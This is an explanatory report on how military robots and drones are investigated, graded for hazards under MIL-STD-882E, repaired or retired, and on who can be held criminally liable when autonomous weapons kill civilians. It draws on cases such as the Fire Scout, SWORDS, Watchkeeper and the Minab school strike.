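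The defence force did not publish the full report, so the public could not check its findings. Lekota had promised to make the results public, but his spokesperson said in January 2008 that the whole report was unlikely to be released (Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008)). Under a later minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, the government confirmed that the report was complete and said the chief of the defence force would brief her on its findings if she asked. An opposition politician, Pieter Groenewald, again demanded its release and asked why other safety pins had not stopped the gun (Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*).

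Lohatlha also shows why an investigation should extend to the supplier. Ten of the Army's 48 guns were already damaged, and it could have found the problem by inspecting them if it had known to look. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a civilian regulator, investigated both the Ministry of Defence and a contractor, Rheinmetall BAE Systems Land, after a tank gun exploded in 2017 and killed two soldiers. HSE says the contractor was responsible for producing the safety case, the documented argument that the tank and its gun were safe to use.

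### Who counts the civilians?

A drone's logs can show what it attacked but often not who died. Investigators have to compare the logs with hospital records, photographs and witnesses' accounts. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan of 133 actions to do this better, and Congress required it to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. In December 2023 the Pentagon issued an instruction that set rules for assessing and responding to civilian harm.

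The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives. That month the acting under secretary for policy and the Army secretary each proposed major changes to the plan. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but officials acted as if he had. They ended funding for a shared database due to start on 1 October 2025, stopped holding steering committee meetings, and lost or reassigned many staff. An official at one combatant command said it had largely given up its civilian-harm work by March 2025.

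The plan was in trouble before then. The steering committee did not assign the offices mainly responsible for the plan's actions until December 2024, and 15 parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people. The Intercept (2026) reported that a former chief of harm assessments at the center nevertheless called the inspector general's report a "whitewash" for playing down the cuts. A later Intercept article reported that the center shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, and was developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. An assistant could help nine people sort through reports, but they would still have to find witnesses and check its output.

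It is less clear whether the cuts are illegal. Army Times (2026) quotes an accusation at a House hearing that the department is "in violation of the law right now". The inspector general concluded only that the department may not be complying with its own policy, which federal law requires it to have. The law also requires the center, which arguably still exists with nine employees. But the department asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal that requirement, which suggests that officials knew it was an obstacle. The under secretary for policy rejected the inspector general's recommendation to draw up a plan to comply with the law.

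In May 2026, on the day the inspector general's findings came out, the commander of the war in Iran said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept pointed out that the abandoned database could have helped to corroborate them.

The most important test of these arrangements so far involved missiles, not a robot. On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawks hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the investigation, although his own command had carried out the attack. Hegseth said the investigating officer was a general, and Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reported that the officer came from outside Central Command. This was better than using someone on Cooper's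 staff, but the results still went to Cooper.

Everything known about the findings comes from anonymous officials. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports their account that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The officials attributed the strike to a series of smaller failures, including outdated intelligence, hurried planning, too much reliance on AI tools and cuts in civilian-protection staff. They also said the investigation had been all but complete for months, though the Pentagon maintained publicly that it was still under way.

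UN investigators finished first, reporting in September that they had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, but their 18-page report is not binding (Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the American report until after the November elections at the earliest. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. But the Pentagon decides when the report is complete, so it could delay the deadline by keeping the investigation open.

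## Who decides whether the robot is repaired, returned to service or retired?

If one robot has a bent frame or a burnt-out motor, the unit's own maintenance staff can often repair it and return it to service. If the fault may be in the design or the software, an American unit cannot decide alone how to handle it. Officials in the acquisition chain decide what to repair, and one of them must take responsibility in writing for any danger that remains, a step the Pentagon calls risk acceptance. Retiring a whole model is usually a separate decision. Ministers, service chiefs and legislators make it, often with more concern for money and newer equipment than for the fault.

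### Grading a hazard

American engineers grade hazards using the Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. The edition now in force is an amended version, the Air Force's *STANDARD PRACTICE SYSTEM SAFETY* (2023).

Engineers first consider how bad an accident could be. The 2012 text classes an accident as catastrophic if it could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, do serious and irreversible environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. A critical accident could partly disable someone for life, put three or more people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. A marginal accident could make someone miss a day's work or cause at least $100,000 of damage, and anything smaller is negligible. Because one possible death is enough for the top class, the scale puts a robot that could crush a mechanic in the same class as one that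 could blow up a barracks.

Engineers then estimate how likely the accident is. An appendix to the standard gives example numerical bands, which programmes don't have to use. Severity and probability together determine the risk level.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (from 1 in 100 up to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
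| Occasional (from 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (from 1 in a million up to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) sets out who may accept a risk, depending on its level. A programme manager may accept Low and Medium risks. A Serious risk goes to a programme executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes. Only the acquisition executive who heads a service's buying organisation, or the Pentagon's equivalent, may accept a High risk. Before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk, a representative of the forces that use the robot, at an equivalent level to the accepting official, must also agree.

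### Two deaths in 400 lifetimes

Suppose an armed ground robot occasionally lurches forward while soldiers are reloading it. Before the Army fields it, engineers estimate that this fault will kill someone in one of every 2,000 machine lifetimes. That probability, 0.0005, is classed as Remote. Because the accident could kill, the table rates the risk as Serious. The programme executive officer accepts the risk, with the agreement of the users' representative.

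The Army then uses the robots for the equivalent of 400 lifetimes, and the fault kills two soldiers. The new estimate is 2 ÷ 400 = 0.005, ten times the old one. This falls in the Occasional category, so the risk rises to High and the decision moves up to the Army's acquisition executive.

The engineers had probably underestimated the danger. If the first estimate had been right, the chance of two or more deaths in 400 lifetimes would have been only about 2 percent. With only two accidents, though, the Army might just have been unlucky.

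Even if Directive 3000.09 calls for no new senior review, the standard requires officials to formally accept the risk when it turns out to be greater than expected. The standard sets no deadline for this decision. Until officials make it, the soldiers depend on a commander or safety official to suspend the robots' use.

The Army could also reduce the risk before asking anyone to accept it. The standard ranks the remedies, starting with a design that removes the hazard and ending with warning signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Suppose engineers fit a switch that cuts power to the wheels whenever the ammunition hatch is open, and tests bring the estimate down to 1 in 5,000. The risk is then Serious again, and the programme executive officer can accept it. Telling soldiers to stand clear of the wheels would be much cheaper, but the standard advises against relying on procedures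 alone when an accident could kill someone.

The unit used to measure probability can change the risk grade. Programmes may measure it per lifetime, per mile or per hour of use, among other things. If each robot lasts 10,000 hours, the first estimate is one death in 20 million hours and the second is one in two million. Both are Improbable under the example bands, so the risk stays at Medium and the programme manager can accept it, even after two soldiers have died. A careful programme would adjust the bands to fit its unit, and the standard requires it to record its numerical definitions. An investigator should check those definitions before looking at the grade.

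The method also grades hazards one at a time. If a robot has 20 separate faults, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing someone, the combined chance of a death is about 1 in 100. A single fault that dangerous would be graded High, but a programme executive officer could accept all 20 smaller ones, and the acquisition executive might never see the combined risk.

### Software that nobody can stop in time

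Engineers cannot use past records to estimate how likely software is to fail, as they can for a gearbox. MIL-STD-882E therefore grades software by how bad an accident could be and how much control the software has over dangerous equipment. The top category of control, "autonomous", is for software that controls such equipment with no reliable means of detecting a problem and stepping in safely. The category does not depend on whether the software chooses targets, so the software of a driverless fuel truck could be autonomous under the safety standard even though Directive 3000.09 does not cover the truck.

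If autonomous software could cause a catastrophic or critical accident, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. If the programme skips any of this work, it must record a High risk. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a case for accepting the risk. A senior official can therefore send a robot into combat with software that has been only partly checked, but the record should show who accepted the risk.

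Analysing the code works poorly for a neural network, the kind of program that most drones use to recognise objects. Its behaviour depends on millions of numbers learned from examples, and no engineer can read through them to find the ones that cause it to mistake a tractor for a tank. Engineers therefore have to rely mainly on testing, which covers only the situations that testers think to try.

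The Pentagon updated a separate guide for uncrewed systems in August 2021, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2022). A 2024 presentation published by NDIA, a defence industry association, shows that a technical working group had identified 62 gaps in MIL-STD-882E and that officials were considering a successor, MIL-STD-882F. The 2023 edition of the standard was still current in June 2026.

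### Britain's duty holders

In British military aviation, including drones, the decision depends more on a person than on a grade. The rules, set out in the Ministry of Defence's *RA 1020*, draw heavily on Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, which killed 14 servicemen. He found that responsibility for the Nimrod's safety had been spread over too many people.

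Each service chief is a senior duty holder and appoints other duty holders by name. An operating duty holder, a two-star officer, owns the safety case for each type of aircraft in his or her area. Below that are delivery duty holders, usually station commanders, although someone more junior may fill the role for small drones. Each duty holder is personally and legally accountable for keeping the risk to life tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Roughly, this means reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. Their duty extends to members of the public whom the flying may affect. A duty holder who cannot show that the risk is low enough should stop routine flying.

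Duty holders answer to the Defence Secretary through their own chain, and the ordinary chain of command is not allowed to try to influence their safety decisions. The ministry says this creates "beneficial tension" between air safety and delivery.

An operational commander can still overrule the limits in an emergency. Suppose a duty holder has forbidden a drone to fly in icing conditions, and a patrol under fire needs the drone's camera. The commander may send it, but takes over responsibility for the extra risk and must justify the decision afterwards. The ministry regards 72 hours as the longest reasonable period for an override, except in the most exceptional circumstances. By then the duty holder should have extended the limits or the flights should have stopped. If the commander and duty holder still disagree, they can take the dispute as high as the Chief of the Defence Staff.

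Under the same rules, if a duty holder objects that a budget cut will make flying unsafe and is overruled, a named senior official must take responsibility for that decision. The duty holder can still refuse the extra risk and stop the flying.

The advantage of the American method is that a growing danger goes to a more senior official, who can find the money to fix it. The British method makes it harder to lose sight of the total risk, or to claim afterwards that somebody else was responsible, because one officer, the duty holder, owns the safety case for the whole aircraft. But it covers only aircraft accidents, so it does not apply to ground robots or to the choice of targets, such as when operators use an airworthy drone to attack the wrong house.

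### The helicopter that flew towards Washington

On 2 August 2010, an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed US Navy helicopter, lost contact with its operators about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. Its software should have taken it back to base, but it flew 23 miles towards Washington and into restricted airspace. The operators switched to another control station, regained control and landed it safely. According to Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace*, nobody reported a conflict with any crewed aircraft.

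The Navy grounded every Fire Scout. FlightGlobal (2010) reported that by late August the Navy had found the software fault, written a correction and imposed operating restrictions. The investigators were about to brief the Navy's leadership, and the Navy expected to resume flights in early September. It then planned to resume on 20 September and moved the flights from Maryland to Yuma, Arizona (Military Periscope's *Fire Scout UAVs Ready To Return To Flight* (2010)), where a helicopter that strayed would have a large area of empty desert around it.

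The Navy was sensible to stop the whole fleet, because the fault might have been in every aircraft, and to combine a repair with limits in case the repair did not work. But The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) describes an unfortunate action by a user as well as a software error, so new code alone may not have solved the problem. Published accounts name the captain who explained the incident, but not the officer who grounded the fleet or the one who let it fly again.

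Two more accidents led to another suspension in 2012. On 30 March, a Fire Scout returning to the frigate USS Simpson could not lock on to the ship's automatic landing system, so its operators ditched it in the sea. A week later, another crashed in Afghanistan. Naval Air Systems Command's *Navy investigates unmanned helicopter mishaps* describes the accidents as unrelated and the cause of the second as still unknown. The Navy suspended flights by all 14 aircraft while it reviewed their performance and its operating procedures. It kept using this version of the Fire Scout for about another decade.

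### The armed robots in Iraq

In 2007 the US Army sent three SWORDS robots to Iraq, each a small tracked vehicle with a machine gun that a soldier fired by remote control. In April 2008 Kevin Fahey, the Army's programme executive officer for ground combat systems, told a robotics conference that the gun had started moving when nobody intended it to. Popular Mechanics reported that the Army had withdrawn the robots from Iraq. Other outlets soon claimed that the robots had turned their guns on American soldiers.

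The Army and the maker, Foster-Miller, denied most of this. They said all three robots were still in Iraq and that none had moved unexpectedly there. A Foster-Miller executive described three incidents in tests before the Army certified the robots as safe. One came from a loose wire and another from broken solder. In the third, testers left a robot on a steep slope until its motor overheated and shut off, and it slid down. The company had fitted duplicate wiring and stronger joints. Popular Mechanics then corrected its story.

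The correction is more believable than the original report. It explains the particular faults, and it fits what Fahey said, because he had not said when the gun moved. The Army and the company both had an interest in defending the robot, but a withdrawal from Iraq would have been hard to hide from the soldiers using it.

The robots nevertheless achieved very little. Safety officials had cleared them, but commanders kept them in fixed positions behind sandbags, where a machine gun on a tripod would have done much the same job. The Army never bought SWORDS in large numbers, those in charge of the budget let the program lapse, and Foster-Miller went on to develop a successor. No single person needed to order the robot's retirement, and an investigator would probably find no such order.

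### The drone boats off California

In the summer of 2025, during a US Navy test off California, a software fault left one drone boat stationary. A second ran into its side, jumped over its deck and landed in the sea beyond. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, but he survived. Reuters reported both accidents that August and attributed them to software failures and human error.

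The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the companies that supplied software to control the boats. This put pressure on a supplier without scrapping the boats. But pausing a contract does not stop anybody from using software already on a boat. Stopping that use takes a separate order from whoever controls the boats. The published reports are much clearer about what happened to the contract than about who decided when it was safe to test again.

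The Wall Street Journal later reported another failure from that May, in which more than a dozen boats running Anduril's software stopped in the water during an exercise. Anduril answered that tests exist to find such problems. That is fair, and canceling every robot that fails a test would be a mistake. The capsized boat is harder to excuse this way because it put a person in danger who was not supposed to be the subject of the test.

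### Watchkeeper

Watchkeeper is an unarmed surveillance drone that Thales built for the British Army. Ministers say it entered service in 2010, while Army Technology gives 2014. The Army ordered 54. Bad weather in Britain forced the Army to move some training and trials to Ascension Island in the South Atlantic. By 2018 the programme was £200 million over budget and had lost five aircraft in crashes, according to The Aviationist's *Watchkeeper Withdrawal Now Scheduled for March 2027* (2025). By late 2024 the programme had lost eight aircraft, mostly in Wales, or 15 percent of the fleet.

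The Army paused flights after losing two of the aircraft in early 2017, then resumed them. It kept the type in service despite further losses and expected to use it until 2042.

A politician, then Defence Secretary John Healey, ended the programme. On 20 November 2024 he announced in *Defence Programmes Developments* (Healey, 2024) that Watchkeeper would retire "from March 2025", along with several ships and helicopters. He said that drone technology had advanced rapidly since Watchkeeper's introduction, especially in Ukraine, that the defence budget was under serious pressure, and that the military chiefs backed his decisions. His statement did not mention the crashes. Jennings, in *UK to scrap Watchkeeper as cost-saving measure*, treated the retirement mainly as a way to save money.

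The Army is in fact keeping Watchkeeper until March 2027, a date that Luke Pollard, a junior minister, gave in a reply that UK Defence Journal reported in 2025. Healey's "from" may have meant the start of a gradual withdrawal, but few readers would have expected it to take two years. The extra time will cost £95.7 million, about three-fifths of the £156 million then budgeted for a replacement. Healey's whole package of retirements was supposed to save up to £150 million in its first two years. If the ministry had counted on avoiding Watchkeeper's costs, much of that saving has been lost.

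Retiring Watchkeeper at once would have left the Army without a drone of this kind until the replacement arrived, which explains the delay. The ministry has since chosen the Tekever AR5 and may spend up to £400 million over ten years on as many as 24 of them, Janes reports. The first was due in November 2026, so the two types should overlap for a few months.

### Safety is seldom the reason

Nobody retired a model for being unsafe in any of the four cases. Safety problems more often lead to a suspension, a repair and a return to service, which is usually reasonable because engineers can correct most faults. Safety problems can also contribute to retirement indirectly, because every crash makes a fleet smaller and more expensive per aircraft. Eventually a minister can retire the fleet on grounds of cost without having to discuss whether it was safe.

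The reason a robot is retired affects what happens next. If it is merely obsolete, another country could safely use it. If its software sometimes ignores a command to stop, the force has to warn every other user and check whether a newer robot contains the same code. MIL-STD-882E recommends reassessing old software functions when engineers connect them to a larger system, but the engineers will not look for a danger if the official record attributes the retirement to a tight budget.

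The US Congress can keep a robot flying against the wishes of the service that owns it. In 2012 the Air Force proposed retiring 18 Block 30 Global Hawk surveillance drones. It thought the U-2, a crewed spy plane from the 1950s, could do the same work more cheaply, and expected to save $2.5 billion over five years. Congress required the Air Force to keep operating the drones until the end of 2014. By then the Air Force had changed its mind and wanted to retire the U-2 instead. It got rid of its Block 30s several years later.

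Members of Congress were certainly motivated in part by protecting jobs, but the Air Force's own change of mind suggests that they were right to ask for more time. The power to block a retirement would be much more dangerous if it forced a service to keep flying a drone it considered unsafe, so any law that prevents a retirement should leave the service free to ground the aircraft.

Congress can also force robots out of service. In August 2017 the Army ordered its units to stop using drones made by the Chinese company DJI over data security concerns. Congress went further in the defence act for 2020, which barred the Pentagon from buying or operating Chinese-made drones, with some exceptions. The drones flew well enough, but their maker or the Chinese government might get access to what they recorded.

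British ministers have more discretion. Healey announced Watchkeeper's retirement to Parliament but did not need a separate vote on it. Members could ask questions, and most of what the public knows about the delay and its cost comes from the replies.

### Where retired robots go

The military may store a retired robot, use its parts to keep others running, or transfer it to another user. If the robot contains secret equipment that can't be removed, the military may have to destroy it. Investigators and courts may still need a robot that has hurt someone, so its owner should keep it and a copy of its software until they have finished.

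Storing a robot keeps open the option of bringing it back, but it costs money. According to Healey's statement, two idle Navy amphibious ships were still costing about £9 million a year, although one had last been to sea in 2017 and the other in 2023. A stored robot may also miss software corrections, so it could return to service with a fault that engineers have removed from every other machine.

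The military reassigns some retired robots to other work. The Pentagon has set aside about two dozen retired Global Hawks to monitor tests of very fast missiles, a task that used to require ships. These surveillance drones are well suited to the task, and reassigning them keeps expensive aircraft in use without sending them back to war.

Giving a robot to an ally can cost more than it appears to. In 2023 General Atomics offered Ukraine two of its own Reapers for a dollar, but Ukraine would have had to pay about $10 million to prepare and ship them and about $8 million a year to keep them running. The deal also needed the American government's consent. Britain has ruled out sending its Watchkeepers to Ukraine. Militarnyi's *UK Will Not Send Watchkeeper Drones to Ukraine; Fleet to Be Decommissioned* reports that Pollard considered them outdated, given how quickly Ukrainian drones were developing,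 and said Britain was concentrating on cheaper drones of comparable ability. UAS Vision's *UK Will Not Send Watchkeeper Drones to Ukraine* adds that the ministry has budgeted £115.9 million for Watchkeeper between the announcement of its retirement and March 2027.

American police forces have received several hundred surplus military robots, according to a 2016 count by Bard College's Center for the Study of the Drone. Police use them mostly to inspect suspected bombs and look into buildings. Since 2021, federal law has barred the Pentagon from giving police armed drones through its surplus equipment programme. But a police force could attach a weapon to a robot that arrived without one, and Directive 3000.09 would not apply. A robot that the Army considers retired may therefore still be in use elsewhere, with fewer people checking it.

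### Project Agincourt

Hegseth set up Project Agincourt on 30 September 2026 to prepare for the Autonomous Warfare Command. Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, leads it with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. They report directly to Hegseth.

The President can create the command under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, according to National Law Review. The Senate would have to confirm the command's four-star commander, and Congress might have to pass a law before the command could have its own budget and buying powers. Vincent reports that the Pentagon plans to send its choice of commander to Trump by 7 January 2027. The Democrats will control the Senate by then, so senators could question the nominee about safety before voting.

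West and Strasiser described their method in a 19 October letter reported by MeriTalk. Competitions, exercises and combat performance "will determine which systems scale, and which are cut". Commanders would choose the mix of robots that suited their region, because a war in the Pacific would require different machines from one in Europe. The Pentagon would not declare robots "ready on paper". The project's office is to stay small for now. The services will keep most of the money and do most of the buying, but the office can recommend where the money should go.

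The proposal addresses a real problem. The British Army kept Watchkeeper through years of crashes and rising costs, and expected to keep it for nearly two decades more. A rule that retired robots for performing badly in the field could have ended its service much sooner. Soldiers also notice some problems that engineers miss, such as a control screen that nobody can read in sunlight.

But a robot can perform very well in combat and still be unsafe. A drone that destroys twice as many tanks as its rival but occasionally attacks a friendly vehicle would win a competition scored only on tanks destroyed. The judges would also have to count attacks on friendly vehicles and civilians, and they would need enough trials to detect a rare fault.

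The ground robot that lurches during reloading shows how many trials this might take. If the original estimate of one death in 2,000 lifetimes is right, there is a 97.5 percent chance that 50 robots would serve out their whole lives without killing anyone. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate was no higher than one in 2,000, the Army would need about 6,000 lifetimes without a death. No exercise is that large. A war might be, since Ukraine uses that many drones in a day or so, but it would provide the evidence only if units reported accidents. They have little time to do so, and less reason to if they might lose a weapon they like.

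Merging the two chains would also weaken the risk-acceptance process. At present, an acquisition official signs for a Serious or High risk, and a representative of the users has to agree. Under the new arrangement, both could work for the same four-star commander. Any disagreement between them would then be within one commander's staff, even though the form would still have two signatures.

The speed would come mainly from letting operators and engineers work together, and Congress could allow that without giving the command the final decision on safety. The command could choose, buy and modify its robots, but would need the agreement of an official outside the command before accepting a High risk or returning a suspended model to service. That official would need a short deadline, perhaps a few days in wartime. In an emergency the commander could go ahead without agreement, as in Britain,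 but would have to take personal responsibility for the risk and explain the decision afterwards.

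## Which people can be punished?

Suppose an autonomous ground robot is guarding a road near the front. Its software classifies a minibus carrying a family as an enemy troop carrier, and the robot opens fire and kills everyone inside. A sergeant was operating the robot and could have stopped it. The battalion commander had chosen the road and the kinds of target. A programme executive officer, an official in the acquisition chain, had accepted the risk that the software would sometimes misidentify a vehicle. A developer at the manufacturer had trained the software.

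Whether any of them could go to prison depends mainly on what they knew. Lawyers would distinguish between a deliberate attack, a known risk and an accident, even though the robot did the same thing each time. The shooting would be a deliberate attack if the commander knew that only civilians used the road and wanted to scare them off it. The case would be one of known risk if nobody wished civilians harm but tests had shown that the robot mistook one minibus in 50 for a troop carrier. The shooting would be an accident if the robot had passed every test and the shooting surprised everyone.

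### Intent and war crimes

People are directly liable for war crimes they commit, order or knowingly help to commit. The crime that best fits the minibus is attacking civilians. Under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), a person commits this crime only by intentionally directing an attack against civilians.

In the deliberate attack, the commander is plainly guilty. The robot was a weapon like a mortar, and it makes no legal difference that software picked the moment to fire. Intent may be easier to prove than usual because the robot's settings contain the commander's instructions, and a file that lists every vehicle on the road as a target is better evidence than a soldier's memory of an order. The sergeant is also guilty if he knew the plan and launched the robot anyway, since an order to kill civilians is so obviously unlawful that obeying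 it is no defence. The official and the developer are not guilty, because they finished their work months earlier and knew nothing of the plan.

The same reasoning applies to the Russian drone that somebody sent to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. A court would ask whether the station was a lawful target and what the sender knew about it. It would matter much less which propane tank the drone selected.

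If the shooting was an accident, nobody is directly liable. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, reached this conclusion in *War Torts* (2016) for commanders, programmers and manufacturers, provided that none of them intended the violation or acted recklessly.

Lawyers disagree about whether knowing of the risk is enough to make the commander guilty. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, explains that the ICC's appeals judges treat a consequence as intended only if there was virtual certainty that it would follow. Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully", which the Red Cross's commentary takes to include recklessness, roughly meaning seeing a serious danger and accepting it without good reason. The commander could therefore be guilty under the protocol but not under the ICC's Rome Statute.

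The traffic on the road could decide whether the prosecution needs the recklessness standard. If two minibuses pass each day, and the robot mistakes one in 50 for troop carriers, it has about a 4 percent chance of firing on at least one in a day. If 100 pass each day, the chance is 87 percent, and the chance of a whole week without a mistake is less than one in a million. A commander who knew these figures and left the robot on the busy road for a week would have been virtually certain that it would kill civilians. The defence could still argue that the commander had directed the robot against troop carriers, and that hitting a minibus was a failure of the attack, not its purpose. On the quiet road, the prosecution would need the recklessness standard.

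Each of the four people may have known only part of this. The official and the developer knew how often the robot made mistakes, but not where the Army would use it. The sergeant could see the traffic but may never have heard about the test results. The commander was best placed to know both.

A commander who never asked about the test results is harder to convict. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that commanders must reasonably foresee a weapon's effects, and that nobody can lawfully use a system they cannot reliably understand in the circumstances. But failing to foresee something is usually negligence, and negligence is not enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of Commanders* points out that a commander can break the law of war without committing a war crime as the ICC defines it.

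Whether a commander can be punished also depends on nationality. Britain has joined both treaties, and its courts can try the war crimes in the Rome Statute. The United States has joined neither, but the ICC claims jurisdiction over Americans for crimes in the territory of its member states. American prosecutors normally charge their own troops with ordinary military offences, such as murder, instead of war crimes.

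### Command responsibility, element by element

A commander can also be guilty because of a subordinate's crime. The modern doctrine goes back to General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whose troops massacred civilians in the Philippines. An American military commission convicted him in 1945 for failing to control them. The doctrine is now in Article 28 of the Rome Statute and Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I. *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), treats the doctrine as customary law in both international and civil wars, which means it also binds states that have not joined the treaties.

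The prosecution must first prove that the commander had effective control over the person who committed the crime, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish it. When the ICC tried Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had committed murder and rape, the judges looked for signs of control such as the power to give orders, discipline or promote people, and control weapons and money. The battalion commander has this kind of control over the sergeant. The developer does not, and neither does the official, because the sergeant is not in the acquisition chain.

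The subordinate must also have committed a crime or been about to commit one. This is easy to prove if the sergeant deliberately set the robot to attack civilians. If it was an accident, there is no crime for the commander to answer for.

The commander must also have known about the crime or been at fault for not knowing. Article 28, in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, covers military commanders who "should have known". The test in ICRC's *Article 86* (1977) is narrower, because the commander must have known or "had information" that pointed to the crime. Suppose the sergeant had used the robot against civilians before. If the commander had an unread report about it in their inbox, they would probably be at fault under both tests. If the commander had never arranged for anyone to report such things, only the "should have known" test might apply. According to a commentary in the International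 Criminal Court's records, the conference that negotiated Article 86 had dropped that phrase.

Civilian superiors get more leeway than military commanders. Under the part of Article 28 quoted in the University of Nottingham's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*, they are responsible only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. If the developer had deliberately trained the robot to attack civilians, the developer's boss could be punished for knowing about it or ignoring clear warnings, but not for careless management alone.

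Finally, the commander must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime, punish it or report it to the authorities. These measures could include training soldiers in the law, demanding reports on attacks and withdrawing the robot, but commanders do not have to do the impossible. The ICC convicted Bemba in 2016, but its appeals judges acquitted him two years later, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how little he could do from another country. Under the Rome Statute, the crime must also have happened "as a result" of the failure to control the troops. Peace and Justice Initiative's *The Doctrine of Superior/Command Responsibility* notes some doubt about whether the doctrine requires such a link outside the ICC.

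### Can a robot be a subordinate?

Some lawyers would fill the gap in responsibility left by an accident by treating the robot as the commander's subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, compare a person's control over an autonomous weapon with a commander's control over soldiers, because a commander can direct the weapon, restrict it to an area or withdraw it. They add that a superior can be guilty even when the subordinate has an excuse, such as a mental illness. They therefore argue that the weapon should only need to have performed the forbidden act, even though a machine cannot intend anything.

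Spadaro rejects the argument that a robot is a subordinate because its commander can restrict or withdraw it. Commanders can do the same with an ordinary gun, and nobody calls a gun a subordinate. Article 87 of the protocol refers to members of the armed forces and "other persons", and a robot is neither. Commanders must punish criminal subordinates or hand them over to prosecutors, which is impossible with a robot. Soldiers have a legal excuse only in exceptional cases, whereas no machine can ever form criminal intent. If the robot counted as a subordinate, a commander could be guilty of a war crime that no human had intended.

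*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal. Courts would recognise AI systems as "digital subordinates" and count developers, procurement officers and operators among their commanders, so all four people in the minibus case could face trial. The paper also proposes treating an AI system as a "digital co-perpetrator", which would make people liable if they knowingly relied on it in ways that made unlawful outcomes more likely. Its main examples are Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that recommend targets for people to approve, but its argument would apply even more directly to a robot that selects its own targets.

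The present rules let responsibility disappear among many people. The proposal to treat the official and the developer as commanders would address this without strict liability, which punishes people regardless of fault. But command responsibility is justified by a commander's control, and neither of them could have ordered the sergeant to stop. "More likely" is also a low bar, because nearly every weapon makes some unlawful deaths more likely. A court would have to decide how much additional risk was criminal.

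Spadaro's reading fits current law better. Under Article 22 of the Rome Statute, judges must interpret the definitions of crimes strictly and may not extend them by analogy. Treating a robot as a subordinate is an analogy, although lawyers could argue over whether Article 22 applies to command responsibility as well as to the crimes themselves. If states want to punish commanders or developers for negligence with autonomous weapons, it would be fairer to create a new offence than to extend an existing one after the event.

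Spadaro still holds commanders responsible for training operators, making sure someone reports on attacks, and understanding a weapon well enough to judge whether it can be used lawfully. The first malfunction might not be anyone's crime, but it puts the sergeant and the commander on notice. They can no longer claim to be surprised if they send out the same robot with the same fault. To avoid being held responsible, the commander may have to take the robot out of use until engineers fix it.

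The commander may even be directly liable for a later killing if he or she hid the malfunction from the next operator. Suppose a new sergeant takes over and nobody tells her about the minibus. If the robot kills again, she has committed no crime, so command responsibility doesn't apply. But the commander sent the robot out knowing what was wrong with it, so a prosecutor could charge the commander directly. Whether the charge succeeded would again depend on how certain another killing was and which court heard the case.

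Some military lawyers say there is no gap, because commanders are always accountable for the weapons they use. They mean accountability to superiors as well as criminal guilt, and superiors can end a commander's career without proving a war crime. This fairly describes how armies work, but it does not show that anyone would go to prison for the minibus.

### Lesser charges and discipline

Some offences in American military law require much less than a war crime does. The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for US service members, covers killing through negligence and failing to do one's duty. Commanders can also impose some penalties without a trial.

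| Measure | What it requires | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Involuntary manslaughter | An unlawful killing through serious carelessness, with disregard for foreseeable danger to others | A court-martial |
| Negligent homicide | An unlawful killing through ordinary carelessness that also harms discipline or discredits the armed forces | A court-martial |
| Dereliction of duty | A duty that the person knew or should have known about, and a deliberate or careless failure to do it | A court-martial, or a commander in minor cases |
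| Letter of reprimand | A superior's judgement that the person's conduct fell short | A commander or other senior officer |
| Removal from command | A superior's loss of confidence in the officer | A more senior commander |

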